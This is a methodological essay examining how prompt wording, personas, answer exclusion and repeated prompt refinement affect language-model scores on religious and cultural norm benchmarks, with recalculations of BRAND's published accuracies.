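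Even arbitrary names for the answer options can change a model's judgement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment in which models decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the models' decisions. The models are old (the main one was Llama 2 7B), but the result is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions about a model's moral judgements from one prompt format.

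Label names in norm benchmarks carry meaning, so replacing NormBank's "okay" and "unexpected" with "normal" and "taboo" may have changed some of the labels that models assigned. ISN's comparison cannot show how many, because it used the same names and definitions throughout.

#### One-word answers

BRAND and ISN require a bare label, so a model can't work through a difficult case in its answer. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 prompting methods on moral questions, including some methods that let the model reason before giving its final label. On ETHICS, a set of short scenarios labelled acceptable or unacceptable, the choice of method made little difference to the highest scores. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 94% both with a plain prompt and with worked examples, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93% both with a plain prompt and when it planned its answer first.

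The choice of prompt mattered more on Scruples, where a model reads a real dispute and picks one of five answers about who is at fault. Gemini scored 60% with examples that included short reasons. Its next-best method reached 49%, and examples without reasons did not make its top three. GPT-4.1's best score was also 60%, with a prompt that gave it a role. The border between "expected" and "normal" is more like the fuzzy categories of Scruples than the plain contrast in ETHICS, so adding short reasons to the examples might well change some norm labels. However, the longest reasoning procedures used thousands of extra tokens per item and generally did worse than the short ones.

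### Personas

A *persona* is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *‘A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?’*, tested 34 personas on four models, assigning each persona with three templates. They took questions from NormAd and from EtiCor, a collection of etiquette rules from five world regions. NormAd has the labels yes, no and neutral, while EtiCor has only yes and no. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the templates and, where relevant, over all 34 personas.

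| Model | NormAd, no persona | NormAd, personas | EtiCor, no persona | EtiCor, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.03 | 55.74 | 73.64 | 72.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.50 | 56.87 | 55.00 | 66.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.75 | 46.06 | 54.00 | 59.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.52 | 30.45 | 12.46 | 35.56 |

Mistral's large improvement with a persona still leaves its scores below chance, which is 50% on EtiCor and 33% on NormAd. A model that scores 12% on yes-or-no questions is either getting them systematically backwards or failing to give usable answers. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that a persona improves the model's knowledge of etiquette.

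The averages also hide differences between personas. On NormAd, GPT-4o-mini lost 7.3 points when told to answer as a physically disabled person and 1.7 as an able-bodied one. Mistral scored 13.6 points higher as a woman than as a man, while the difference for GPT-4o-mini was 0.1 points. Being disabled has no obvious bearing on whether it is acceptable to eat with the left hand in India, so these gaps probably come from stereotypes. The stereotype was explicit in some refusals, which gave the assigned disability as the reason for a limited understanding of social norms.

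Telling the models to answer as "a human" changed accuracy by less than two points in every case, so the trait in the persona matters more than the instruction to play a role.

The three wordings of the persona instruction gave reliably different accuracy for Mistral on both datasets and for Llama 3.1 on EtiCor, but not for Gemma 2 or GPT-4o-mini. These accuracies are averages over many personas, so individual answers could have changed even where the average did not reliably differ.

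Kamruzzaman and colleagues excluded refusals, which reached 7.2% for Gemma 2 with the disabled persona on EtiCor, so accuracy covers only the questions that a model answered. They also report that GPT-4o-mini did 22 points worse on Saudi norms when it answered as a transgender man. But the baseline is the model's average for all 75 countries, so some of the gap may exist because the Saudi questions are harder.

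A model told to "Answer as a Hindu" may imitate a believer and draw on stereotypes, whereas "What label applies in Hinduism?" asks it to report a norm. ISN uses both kinds of prompt. Its structured prompt asks for the label "in Iran", while its free-form prompt asks how "someone from Iran" would choose it.

### Are people sensitive to wording too?

Some prompt sensitivity may come from the task rather than from a fault in the model, if people also change their answers when the instructions change. Li and colleagues tested whether people do this by giving them and the models the same altered instructions for rating offensiveness and classifying emotion. They recruited Americans online and had ten people label each text under each of ten instructions. Each person saw only one version of the instructions for a task.

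The team compared sets of answers using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets have the same distribution and grows as they differ. The average divergence from answers to the original instruction was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The higher average doesn't necessarily mean people were more sensitive to wording, because a sample of ten answers per text varies more by chance than the 100 answers the team drew from each model. People's divergence was about the same for nearly every version of the instruction, with a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the models. Most of the divergence among people was thus ordinary disagreement, while the models' answers depended more on which change the team made.

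Some changes did affect people. In the emotion task, replacing the label names with synonyms raised people's divergence to 0.44, from about 0.3 for most other versions. In the offensiveness task, their answers shifted reliably when the team changed the strength or number of the labels or added definitions. Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed label order affect people less than models. But reversing the labels still had a statistically significant effect on people's offensiveness ratings, as did a typing error in the labels in the emotion task. The evidence on label order is fairly weak, because the team ran 18 such significance tests and about one would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if wording had no effect.

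The reference labels in a norm benchmark depend on wording too. Saffari and colleagues' three annotators might have used the middle label differently if it had been called "okay". Li and colleagues found that people and models often gave more similar answers when both had the same instruction. But ISN's test prompt defines "taboo" more loosely than the dataset does, and some apparent errors may come from that difference.

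### How sensitive recent models are

The most worrying figures on prompt wording date from 2024. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews them, including a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, whose worst score was 9.38%. It also covers a study of 20 models and 39 tasks, which found that paraphrasing an instruction could change which model performed best. ISN's results are from the same period.

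Part of that sensitivity may have come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. When the software scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, Gemma 2's accuracy on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer in meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Among the four open models, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

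Rigid scoring can affect norm labels too. If the reference label is "normal" and a model replies "tolerated", the answer is in the right class, but a program that looks for the exact word won't count it. This could explain some of the losses under ISN's free-form template, although the instruction to answer in one word makes that less likely.

Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 27% of the questions, a model was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. On the hardest science questions, this share was 48%. The scores were therefore much steadier than the individual answers.

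The results of *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) seem more reassuring. Theதpaper tests whether models choose to protect a living being before an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of 285 prompts, and two other models rejected any rewrite that altered the meaning or the conditions, leaving 262. Across the four models tested, the rewrites caused no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living being first. Individual choices could still have flipped in both directions and cancelled out, because this result covers only overall frequency. The rewrites also had to keep the two options in their original order, so the test did not cover the kind of change that flipped labels in every model Wang and colleagues tested.

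## Repeated prompt refinement and its effect on results

Researchers rarely keep the first prompt they write. They read some of the model's answers, rewrite the prompt and run it again. This *prompt refinement* often fixes real faults, but rewording can also move a score by ten points or more. A researcher who chooses the wording after seeing the answers can therefore influence the result, intentionally or not.

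### What BRAND's makers disclose

Hossain and colleagues changed their prompts because the models sometimes gave irrelevant answers despite the instruction to reply in one word, but this did not improve performance much. In their limitations section, they add that refinement may not have found the best wording for every model, and that they excluded blank or irrelevant responses from certain models.

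Hossain and colleagues publish only the final prompts. They don't report the earlier prompts or their scores, the number of refinement rounds, or the number of exclusions for each model and language. They also don't say which items they looked at while refining the prompts, or whether "performance" meant accuracy or the share of usable answers.

The reported percentages allow a rough check on how many answers were excluded. BRAND has 242 taboo items specific to one religion, and Llama 3 70B's accuracy on them in English is 88.2%. That figure is impossible with all 242 answers, since 213 correct would be 88.0% and 214 would be 88.4%. The largest total that fits is 238, so at least four answers seem to be missing. A larger share seems to be missing for Gemini 2.0 Flash when prompted for the religion. Its English accuracy on the 53 taboo items specific to Islam is 91.8%, which fits 45 correct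 answers out of 49 and no other total up to 53. Llama and Mistral both scored 98.1% on those items, or 52 out of 53.

These are recalculations, and misprints could produce the same pattern. The paper contains inconsistencies. For example, it gives Gemma's accuracy on "normal" items in Bengali as 0% in a table and 2.1% in the text, and one of those figures could be left over from an earlier prompt.

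### Refining for format and refining for content

Researchers can refine a prompt for format, to get one valid word out of the model, or for content, to get the label they expect. Adding "Answer with exactly one of these three words" refines the format, while adding "Voluntary acts of worship count as Expected" refines the content. Hossain and colleagues were reacting to irrelevant outputs, which suggests they were mainly refining for format.

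Format instructions can change the labels a model chooses, even if the researcher refines them only by counting valid answers, without knowing which ones are right. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) tested up to 16 prompts per task on three models from 2023. When labelling the sentiment of film reviews, Google's PaLM 2 gave valid answers 78% of the time, and 92% when the prompt also asked for an explanation. ChatGPT gave valid answers almost every time with or without that request, but it labelled 34% more content "neutral" when asked to explain its answers. A similar shift towards the middle label in BRAND would raise accuracy on "normal" items and look like better knowledge of religion.

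A stricter format can also make a model give a single label when its answer would otherwise have been that schools of law differ. This makes the answer valid but does not improve it.

### Answers that drop out

When researchers exclude failed answers, a prompt that produces more valid answers also changes which items they score.

| | First prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 80 | 98 |
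| Right answers | 60 | 68 |
| Accuracy on valid answers | 75% | 69% |
| Accuracy on all 100 items | 60% | 68% |

The revised prompt produces more correct answers, but its accuracy on valid answers is lower because the 18 extra items are harder. Performance could therefore have improved or declined even though Hossain and colleagues report that it stayed flat.

Excluding invalid answers can also distort comparisons between models. When Atreja and colleagues had models sort news headlines into nine categories, PaLM 2 got 62% of its valid answers right and ChatGPT 61%. But PaLM 2 often refused the task and gave a valid answer only about 21% of the time, compared with 94% for ChatGPT. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly 13% of all headlines right for PaLM 2 and 57% for ChatGPT. These recalculated figures are approximate because they use averages over all the prompts, but the gap is too wide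 for that to matter.

Failed answers are seldom a random sample. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), language models graded the replies of a dental-hygiene chatbot, and the missing grades clustered in particular models and criteria. Rerunning the failed items at temperature 0 left the same grades missing, so repeating a prompt may not recover the lost answers. In BRAND, the items most likely to fail are those about sex or war, which can trigger a safety refusal, and those with no settled answer.

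Newer models still sometimes fail to give a valid answer. In *AMEL* (2026), a test of how earlier messages affect a model's judgments, 7.09% of 84,088 answers did not yield a yes or no. The rate was 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash but 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28.4% for Qwen3 30B. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes the rate of valid answers for each model, task and prompt, which BRAND does not. Only 1.51% of its answers were invalid.

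One remedy is to count every failure as wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, does this so that a model cannot raise its score by skipping hard questions. The rule suits an exam better than a norm benchmark, where "it depends" is sometimes the best reply. *Enhancing LLM Evaluations* (2024) gives accuracy both with and without the failed answers. *AMEL* also fills in the missing answers in two opposite ways to calculate how far the result could move. Doing this for Gemini's four apparently missing answers about Islam gives a range from 45/53 to 49/53, or 85% to 92%, with the published 91.8% near the top.

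### The best of ten prompts

Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and a researcher tries each on 200 items. Chance will make some scores higher than others. The standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points

If ten prompts all have a true score of 60%, their measured scores will still differ by chance. When those scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, the highest lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The top prompt will score about 60 + 1.54 × 3.5 = 65% although it is no better than the others, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

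The table shows the average gain from luck alone, in percentage points, for different numbers of prompts and items. The smallest set matches BRAND's 27 taboo items specific to Buddhism, and the largest matches all 1,640 items in the labelling test. The calculation is rougher for the smallest set.

| Items | Best of 4 prompts | Best of 10 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 9.7 | 14.5 | 16.7 |
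| 200 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| 1,640 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The amount that luck can add to a chosen prompt's score depends much more on the number of items than on the number of prompts. If Hossain and colleagues compared prompts on all 1,640 items, luck can have added little to overall accuracy. If they tried prompts on a small sample and reported results for the whole dataset, luck added even less, because most of the reported items were not used to choose the prompt. The risk is greatest when a researcher picks a prompt for its score on a small class and then reports that same score.

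These figures assume independent errors, but prompts tested on the same items share much of their error. An easy set of items raises all ten scores together, which doesn't affect which prompt scores highest. If the shared error accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.75, the best of ten prompts on 200 items gains 2.7 points instead of 5.3.

### Automated refinement

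Software called a prompt optimiser can now refine prompts. It has a language model propose new wordings, scores them on labelled examples and keeps the best. Because these programs record every attempt, they provide the clearest measurements of how much choosing the best wording inflates its score.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. A new version was kept only if it beat the current one on a fixed set of items, and they checked the results on 600 other items. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the fixed set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the set-up,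 were real improvements. A person who thinks about each change may do better than a small model, but later rounds of manual refinement may also add less than the scores suggest.

Choosing a prompt by its score can even reverse the conclusion about whether tuning helped. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions. Scoring the winning prompt on the same items used to select it overstated accuracy by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the optimiser. In one set of 44 comparisons, these scores correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt only 21 times. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which repeatedly selects a prompt on one part of the items and scores it on another, was right 42 times. The comparison favours that method because they used its selection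 rule to define the right answer.

When a benchmark compares groups, a researcher may refine a prompt to help whichever group scores lowest, but the resulting gain may be due to chance. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, examined this with a test of toxic comments about eight identity groups. The best of 36 prompts raised the lowest group's accuracy by 1.9 points, but picking the best of 36 prompts that were no better than the original would have produced an average gain of 2.7 points. To calculate this chance gain, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain, resampled the test items 4,000 times and recorded the largest remaining gain each time. Across their three benchmarks, chance gains were about three times larger for the lowest group than for the whole test. Refining a prompt to help the religion that scores lowest in BRAND would carry the same risk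 of mistaking chance for improvement.

Marchenko and Somov found four reliable gains for particular groups on other benchmarks, all with Gemma 3 12B. None of these gains held when they ran the same prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 235B, and two of the prompts made results reliably worse on at least one of those models. BRAND used the same prompts for five models, so if refinement relied mostly on one model's answers, it may have favoured that model in the comparison.

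### Learning the answer key's mistakes

Refinement can also build errors in the answer key into a prompt. Suppose the key wrongly labels optional visits to shrines "expected" on 10 of 200 items, and a model correctly answers "normal". The researcher sees ten apparent errors and adds "Visiting holy places is Expected" to the prompt. The score rises by five percentage points, but the prompt now leads the model to mislabel these visits.

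Testing a refined prompt on held-out items doesn't show whether it has been tuned to reproduce a mistake in the answer key. If the same people labelled those items, the labels probably contain the same mistake, so the score on them rises too. Detecting the mistake requires a judgment from someone who has not seen the key, or a check against a religious source.

Reading through the disagreements between the model's labels and the human labels can help, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends it. The guide points out that the human label is sometimes wrong, and advises keeping the original label on record beside any correction. But a researcher who looks only at disagreements will miss items where both labels share a mistake, and each correction will tend to raise the model's score.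 Checking a random sample of the agreements as well would make the correction fairer.

### The comparison with codebooks

Human annotators work from a codebook, a document that defines each label and gives examples. Teams usually test it on a pilot batch, discuss where they disagreed and rewrite the unclear parts. This is accepted practice, so it seems reasonable for researchers to revise a prompt in the same way. According to *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024), writing prompts can also deepen researchers' understanding of the concept they are studying.

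Fang and colleagues refined a prompt that asked a model to rate how specific students' study goals were, on a scale from 0 to 2. At first, the model matched the experts on three of ten conversations and scored the other seven one point too high. Its explanations showed that it was also giving credit for measurability, which the prompt had not ruled out. After several revisions, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.222 to 0.894. BRAND's models make a similar one-way error, labeling most "normal" items "expected". Defining the border between those labels more clearly in the prompt could be an equally legitimate fix.

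The comparison is valid as long as the final score excludes the pilot items. Fang and colleagues report 0.894, but this figure appears to come from the same ten conversations that guided the revisions, so it measures how well the prompt fits those conversations. They warn that such figures overestimate performance on new text.

Even with separate items, refining a benchmark prompt differs from revising a codebook in that the person refining the prompt already has a finished set of labels to match. A team normally revises its codebook before the final labels exist, and the annotators then label everything under the new rules.

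When a model is used as a tool for labelling data, refining the prompt makes sense because the only goal is better labels. When the model itself is being tested, a heavily refined prompt measures what it can do with expert help, which a believer asking a chatbot about beef won't supply. Performance with and without that help are both useful to measure, but a benchmark should make clear which one it reports.

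### Prompt hacking

In statistics, *p-hacking* means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025) applies the idea to prompts and coins the term PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". Kosch and Feger advise against using language models for most data analysis ("just don't do it"). Benchmark researchers can't follow that advice, because they are studying the models themselves, but the demand for a full record of the prompts also applies to them.

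Prompt hacking doesn't require bad intentions, since a developer may simply report whichever prompt worked best during development, as Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) note in *One prompt is not enough*. They ran six embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search, on 11 tasks with about 40 prompts each. For most of the models, the published score was above the median score across those prompts. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults moved it from fifth place to third. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) also distinguishes accidental from deliberate choices. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), changing only the prompt moved one label's share of a model's answers by 16.8 percentage points.

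Researchers studying bias may be tempted to choose a prompt that makes the model look worse, since a wider gap between religions makes a more striking paper. Nothing suggests that Hossain and colleagues did this. Their remark that refinement changed little is evidence against it, but readers cannot check that remark without the earlier results.

ISN does better with little extra effort. Saffari and colleagues put the structured template in their main tables because it scored better on average, so they used the test data to choose it. But with only two templates and 1,699 norms, luck would add less than one percentage point, far below the difference they found. They also published the free-form results, so readers can see how the choice affected the scores.

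### Safeguards

The most useful safeguard is to develop prompts on a separate set of items. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10–20% of the labelled items to write prompts, 40–60% to choose among the finished prompts and 20–30% to score the chosen prompt once. This split would leave some categories in BRAND with very few items for scoring. Thirty per cent of its 1,640 items is 492, of which only about eight would be taboo norms specific to Buddhism.

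Hossain and colleagues could have refined the label prompt on BRAND's 777 general items, which also have a religion and a reference label, and kept all 1,640 specific items for the test. The two sets have a similar mix of labels, at 64% expected, 21% normal and 15% taboo for the general items and 60%, 26% and 15% for the specific ones (recalculated from the published counts). They could also have hidden the reference labels while fixing format problems, since checking whether an answer is one valid word doesn't require them.

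Fixing a stopping rule in advance prevents a researcher from stopping at a lucky score. For format, the rule might be to stop once every model gives at least 98% valid answers in both languages, or after five versions of the prompt. For content, Fang and colleagues recommend setting a target level of agreement beforehand that is realistic given how well people agree with each other. BRAND has no figure for human agreement, so there was no basis for setting such a target.

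Researchers should log each prompt, its date, the items and models it ran on, the share of valid answers and the score. Kosch and Feger also want them to register their prompts before the study and document any later changes. Registration helps guard against hindsight bias. Marchenko and Somov wrote down 18 predictions before their follow-up studies, and only five held fully.

Publishing the score for every prompt lets readers see whether the chosen prompt's score is typical. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend showing the spread of scores beside the main score, and Marchenko and Somov would also report the number of prompts tried and the gain expected from chance.

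Researchers who have already refined a prompt on their test items can still measure how much the refinement helped by scoring the original and final prompts on new items. Hu and Tang found that doing this with 64 new items removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about six points. BRAND could be checked this way on new norms if its first prompt still exists.

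## What the scores on a religious-norm benchmark show

Hossain and colleagues tested five free-to-use models: Llama 3 70B, Mistral Saba 24B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered the label prompt and the religion prompt for the 1,640 norms specific to one religion, and the scope prompt for the 777 norms that several religions share. The scope prompt asks whether a norm is "general" or "specific", and a model that answers "specific" must then name a religion. Each model answered 4,057 items in English and the same number in Bengali, or about 40,000 across the five models.

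Hossain and colleagues conclude that the models do better in English than in Bengali, show a consistent bias toward Islam, and present religious norms as stricter in English. *Beyond neutrality*, the thesis on the same project, also makes the first two claims. Recalculating from the published tables supports part of each claim and undermines the rest.

### Accuracy on the three labels

These are the published accuracies for the label prompt, in per cent, with Bengali first and English second.

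| Model | Expected | Normal | Taboo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 83.6 / 88.3 | 10.0 / 8.2 | 80.2 / 88.2 |
| Mistral | 46.8 / 81.3 | 43.6 / 14.7 | 79.4 / 89.4 |
| Gemma | 69.7 / 84.6 | 0 / 1.4 | 82.6 / 69.0 |
| Qwen | 59.6 / 89.5 | 35.1 / 9.0 | 78.5 / 79.7 |
| Gemini | 69.7 / 81.3 | 32.8 / 14.7 | 76.3 / 89.4 |

Mistral and Gemini have the same English scores for every label, and for every religion under the religion prompt. Other figures show that the religion scores are Mistral's. Someone probably copied Mistral's row into Gemini's in both places, so Gemini's English label scores are best treated as missing.

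Hossain and colleagues do not publish an overall accuracy, but the class sizes make it easy to work out. The 1,640 norms consist of 976 expected, 422 normal and 242 taboo. For Llama in English, the calculation is

(0.883 × 976 + 0.082 × 422 + 0.882 × 242) / 1,640 = 1,110 / 1,640 = 67.7%

The *majority-class baseline*, the score for giving every item the most common label, is 976/1,640, or 59.5%. The next table compares the models with this baseline. Its last two columns average the three accuracies in the table above, so that each label has equal weight. All figures are recalculated and in per cent.

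| Model | All norms, Bengali | All norms, English | Labels weighted equally, Bengali | Labels weighted equally, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "expected" | 59.5 | 59.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama | 64.2 | 67.7 | 57.9 | 61.6 |
| Mistral | 50.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 61.8 |
| Gemma | 53.7 | 60.9 | 50.8 | 51.7 |
| Qwen | 56.1 | 67.3 | 57.7 | 59.4 |
| Gemini | 61.2 | missing | 59.6 | missing |

In Bengali, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen score below a baseline that always answers "expected". In English, Llama beats that baseline by 8 points and Gemma by 1.4. Gemma's lead could easily be due to chance. Gemma correctly labels about 173 norms that the baseline gets wrong, and mislabels about 150 that the baseline gets right. The difference is 23 norms, with a standard error of √(173 + 150), or about 18.

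In the equal-weight columns, giving the same label to every norm would score 33.3%. Every model scores above 50%, so the models are doing more than repeating one label. Much of the advantage of English comes from the mix of labels. Across the four models with usable figures, switching from Bengali to English raises overall accuracy by about 9 points on average, but the equally weighted score by only about 3. The models choose "expected" more readily in English, which raises overall accuracy because most norms in the benchmark are "expected".

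The "taboo" scores measure only recall, the share of taboo norms that a model labels correctly. They look like the models' main strength, and Hossain and colleagues infer that models are more certain about what is clearly forbidden than about what is optional or encouraged. But recall doesn't count the other norms that a model wrongly labels "taboo". In English, Llama labels about 213 of the 242 taboo norms correctly, but it also mislabels about 114 expected norms, more than 70% of them as "taboo". That adds at least 80 wrong "taboo" labels, and up to 39 more could come from normal norms. Llama's precision on "taboo" is therefore between 58% and 73%, which means that at least a quarter of its "taboo" labels on this dataset are wrong.

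### Label accuracy by religion

The mix of labels also differs between religions. The last column below applies Llama's English accuracy for each label to every religion, so it shows how a hypothetical model that treats all four religions alike would score.

| Religion | Expected, normal, taboo | Always "expected" | Even-handed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | 348, 53, 53 | 76.7% | 78.9% |
| Buddhism | 171, 74, 27 | 62.9% | 66.5% |
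| Hinduism | 281, 141, 92 | 54.7% | 66.3% |
| Christianity | 176, 154, 70 | 44.0% | 57.4% |

An even-handed model would score 21 points higher on Islam than on Christianity, only because the benchmark has fewer "normal" items for Islam. A raw gap of that size would not be evidence of bias.

The usual remedy is to standardise the scores. If a<sub>rk</sub> is a model's accuracy on norms of religion r with label k, and w<sub>k</sub> is label k's share of the whole dataset, the adjusted accuracy for the religion is

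A<sub>r</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> a<sub>rk</sub>

Every religion then has the same mix of labels, and any remaining gap reflects how the model handles that religion's norms. The calculation needs twelve accuracies for each model and language, one for each combination of religion and label.

Hossain and colleagues write that all five models excel at predicting labels for Islam and struggle with Buddhism. This may be true, but nothing published supports it, because they don't report label accuracy for each religion. The detailed table they discuss gives accuracy at naming the *religion*, broken down by label. Their charts of label errors by religion show which wrong labels the models chose, but not how often they were wrong.

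Even adjusted scores would compare the religions on different norms. Islam's items might include more famous or more clearly worded rules than Buddhism's. *MIRAGE* (2026), a benchmark of anti-Muslim bias, avoids this problem by pairing each prompt with another that differs only in a name, an identity noun or an item of dress. *MIRAGE* argues that comparisons between groups without matched content confuse topic with identity and cannot show what causes a difference. BRAND could do the same by asking about one act, such as eating beef or charging interest, in all four religions, with a reference label for each.

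### Why models miss "normal"

In English, no model correctly labels more than 14.7% of the norms in the "normal" category, and Gemma correctly labels 1.4%. Mistral's 43.6% in Bengali is the best result in either language. Models had similar trouble with ISN's middle label, so BRAND's norms alone do not explain the failure. Hossain and colleagues attribute it to models classifying norms by whether a religion allows something, without distinguishing between what it allows and what it encourages. The wording of the label and mistakes in the answer key are also possible causes.

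#### A pull toward yes or no

The English results fit the binary explanation well. When Llama mislabels a normal norm, it chooses "expected" more than 90% of the time. If "expected" and "normal" are merged as "allowed", its accuracy in English rises from 68% to between 89% and 93%. The range reflects the limits that Hossain and colleagues give for the error shares. Always answering "allowed" would score 85% (1,398/1,640), so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. Still, Llama evidently separates allowed norms from taboo ones much better than it separates normal norms from expected ones.

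Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, found a similar tendency to extremes in GPT-4o when they compared its judgments of obligation with people's, on a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation). For everyday sentences without a word such as "must" or "should", people averaged 1.90 and GPT-4o averaged 0.10. With such a word added, people's average rose to 3.33 and GPT-4o's to 4.90.

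The words that triggered the jump matter for BRAND too, because some of its norms are phrased as instructions. A model that treats any instruction as a duty will label a practice "expected" even when it is only permitted. Park and colleagues reduced the bias by giving the models worked examples with reasons, which BRAND's one-word prompt leaves out. Their yes-or-no tests are weaker evidence because the standard question asked whether a sentence was "deontic". A sentence containing "must" arguably is, even when it describes something that isn't a real duty, such as carrying an umbrella.

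The binary explanation fits the Bengali results less well. A model that sorted norms only into allowed and forbidden should rarely use the label "normal" in either language. Yet Mistral correctly labels 43.6% of normal norms in Bengali, compared with 14.7% in English, and Qwen correctly labels 35.1% in Bengali and 9.0% in English.

#### The word "normal"

Definitions in a prompt may have less influence than Hossain and colleagues assume. They find the failure striking because the prompt defines each label. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions of categories but kept their names, as if BRAND's prompt had defined "taboo" as "widely accepted". They checked whether models followed the new definition or the usual meaning of the name. These are the results for Mistral 7B on three sets of political texts, averaged over ten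 swaps.

| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Protests in the United States | 10.75% | 55.80% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.87% | 20.93% |
| Party manifestos | 3.24% | 30.25% |

Most of the remaining answers matched neither. Training two small models on labelled texts made them keep the original meaning more often. It also made one of them follow the new definitions reliably more often, but only on one set of texts. Mishra and colleagues tested small or fairly old models, and BRAND's definition of "normal" stretches the word's everyday meaning rather than reversing it. Still, the experiment shows that a model can largely fail to apply a clear definition it has been given.

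The errors in English suggest that the everyday meaning of "normal" is not their main cause. A model that followed that meaning would mislabel many expected norms as "normal", but the models seldom do this in English. They label 81% to 90% of expected norms correctly, and their errors are mostly "taboo". Hossain and colleagues report that in Bengali, every model except Llama tends to choose "normal" when it mislabels an expected norm, as we would expect if the models followed the everyday meaning. The models may simply be more likely to choose the Bengali term in the prompt than the English one.

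Mistral's higher score on normal norms in Bengali may therefore have little to do with better judgment. It also mislabels 53.2% of expected norms in Bengali. If we assume that three-quarters of those errors are "normal" labels, Mistral would label 40% of expected norms and 44% of normal norms as "normal", which means it can hardly tell them apart.

#### Doubtful reference labels

People may disagree with BRAND's answer key on "normal" more than on the other labels, as ISN's annotators disagreed with one another. But doubtful labels could not explain most of the failure. Suppose that a share q of the 422 "normal" labels are wrong and the norms are really "expected". Suppose also that Llama would call only 20% of the truly normal norms "expected". It calls 88.3% of expected norms "expected", so its rate over the whole class would be

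0.883q + 0.2(1 − q)

Llama's actual rate in English is at least 82.6%, which is 90% of its 91.8% error rate. Solving for q gives (0.826 − 0.2)/(0.883 − 0.2), or 0.92, so more than nine in ten of the "normal" labels would have to be wrong. The answer key is also the same in every language, so it cannot explain the difference between 14.7% and 43.6%.

The poor results on "normal" are BRAND's most solid finding about labels, at least in English. They show that the models rarely use the label as BRAND defines it. One-word answers don't reveal whether a model could explain that a practice is optional if asked in plain words.

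### Naming the religion

In BRAND, "bias toward Islam" means that models name Islam too often when asked which religion a norm belongs to. Elsewhere the phrase can suggest favouritism or hostility, and much of the earlier research concerns hostility. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which 66% of GPT-3's completions about Muslims mentioned violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other groups.

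These are the accuracies for the religion prompt, in per cent, with Bengali first and English second. Gemini's English figures are recalculated.

| Model | Islam | Hinduism | Christianity | Buddhism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 98.7 / 96.1 | 72.9 / 84.6 | 58.6 / 73.6 | 48.3 / 75.8 |
| Mistral | 98.9 / 95.0 | 58.4 / 70.8 | 44.5 / 81.4 | 46.5 / 60.6 |
| Gemma | 98.9 / 85.0 | 59.3 / 71.0 | 50.2 / 94.2 | 40.8 / 63.6 |
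| Qwen | 92.1 / 92.6 | 81.1 / 80.6 | 69.5 / 80.3 | 60.5 / 74.9 |
| Gemini | 99.3 / 91.6 | 83.6 / 84.5 | 66.9 / 86.7 | 60.0 / 74.3 |

Hossain and colleagues print 95% for Gemini on Islam in English. Their more detailed table gives its accuracy on the same norms as 88.5% for normal, 92% for expected and 91.8% for taboo, and no average of those can reach 95%. Weighting them by the number of norms gives

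(0.885 × 53 + 0.92 × 348 + 0.918 × 53) / 454 = 91.6%

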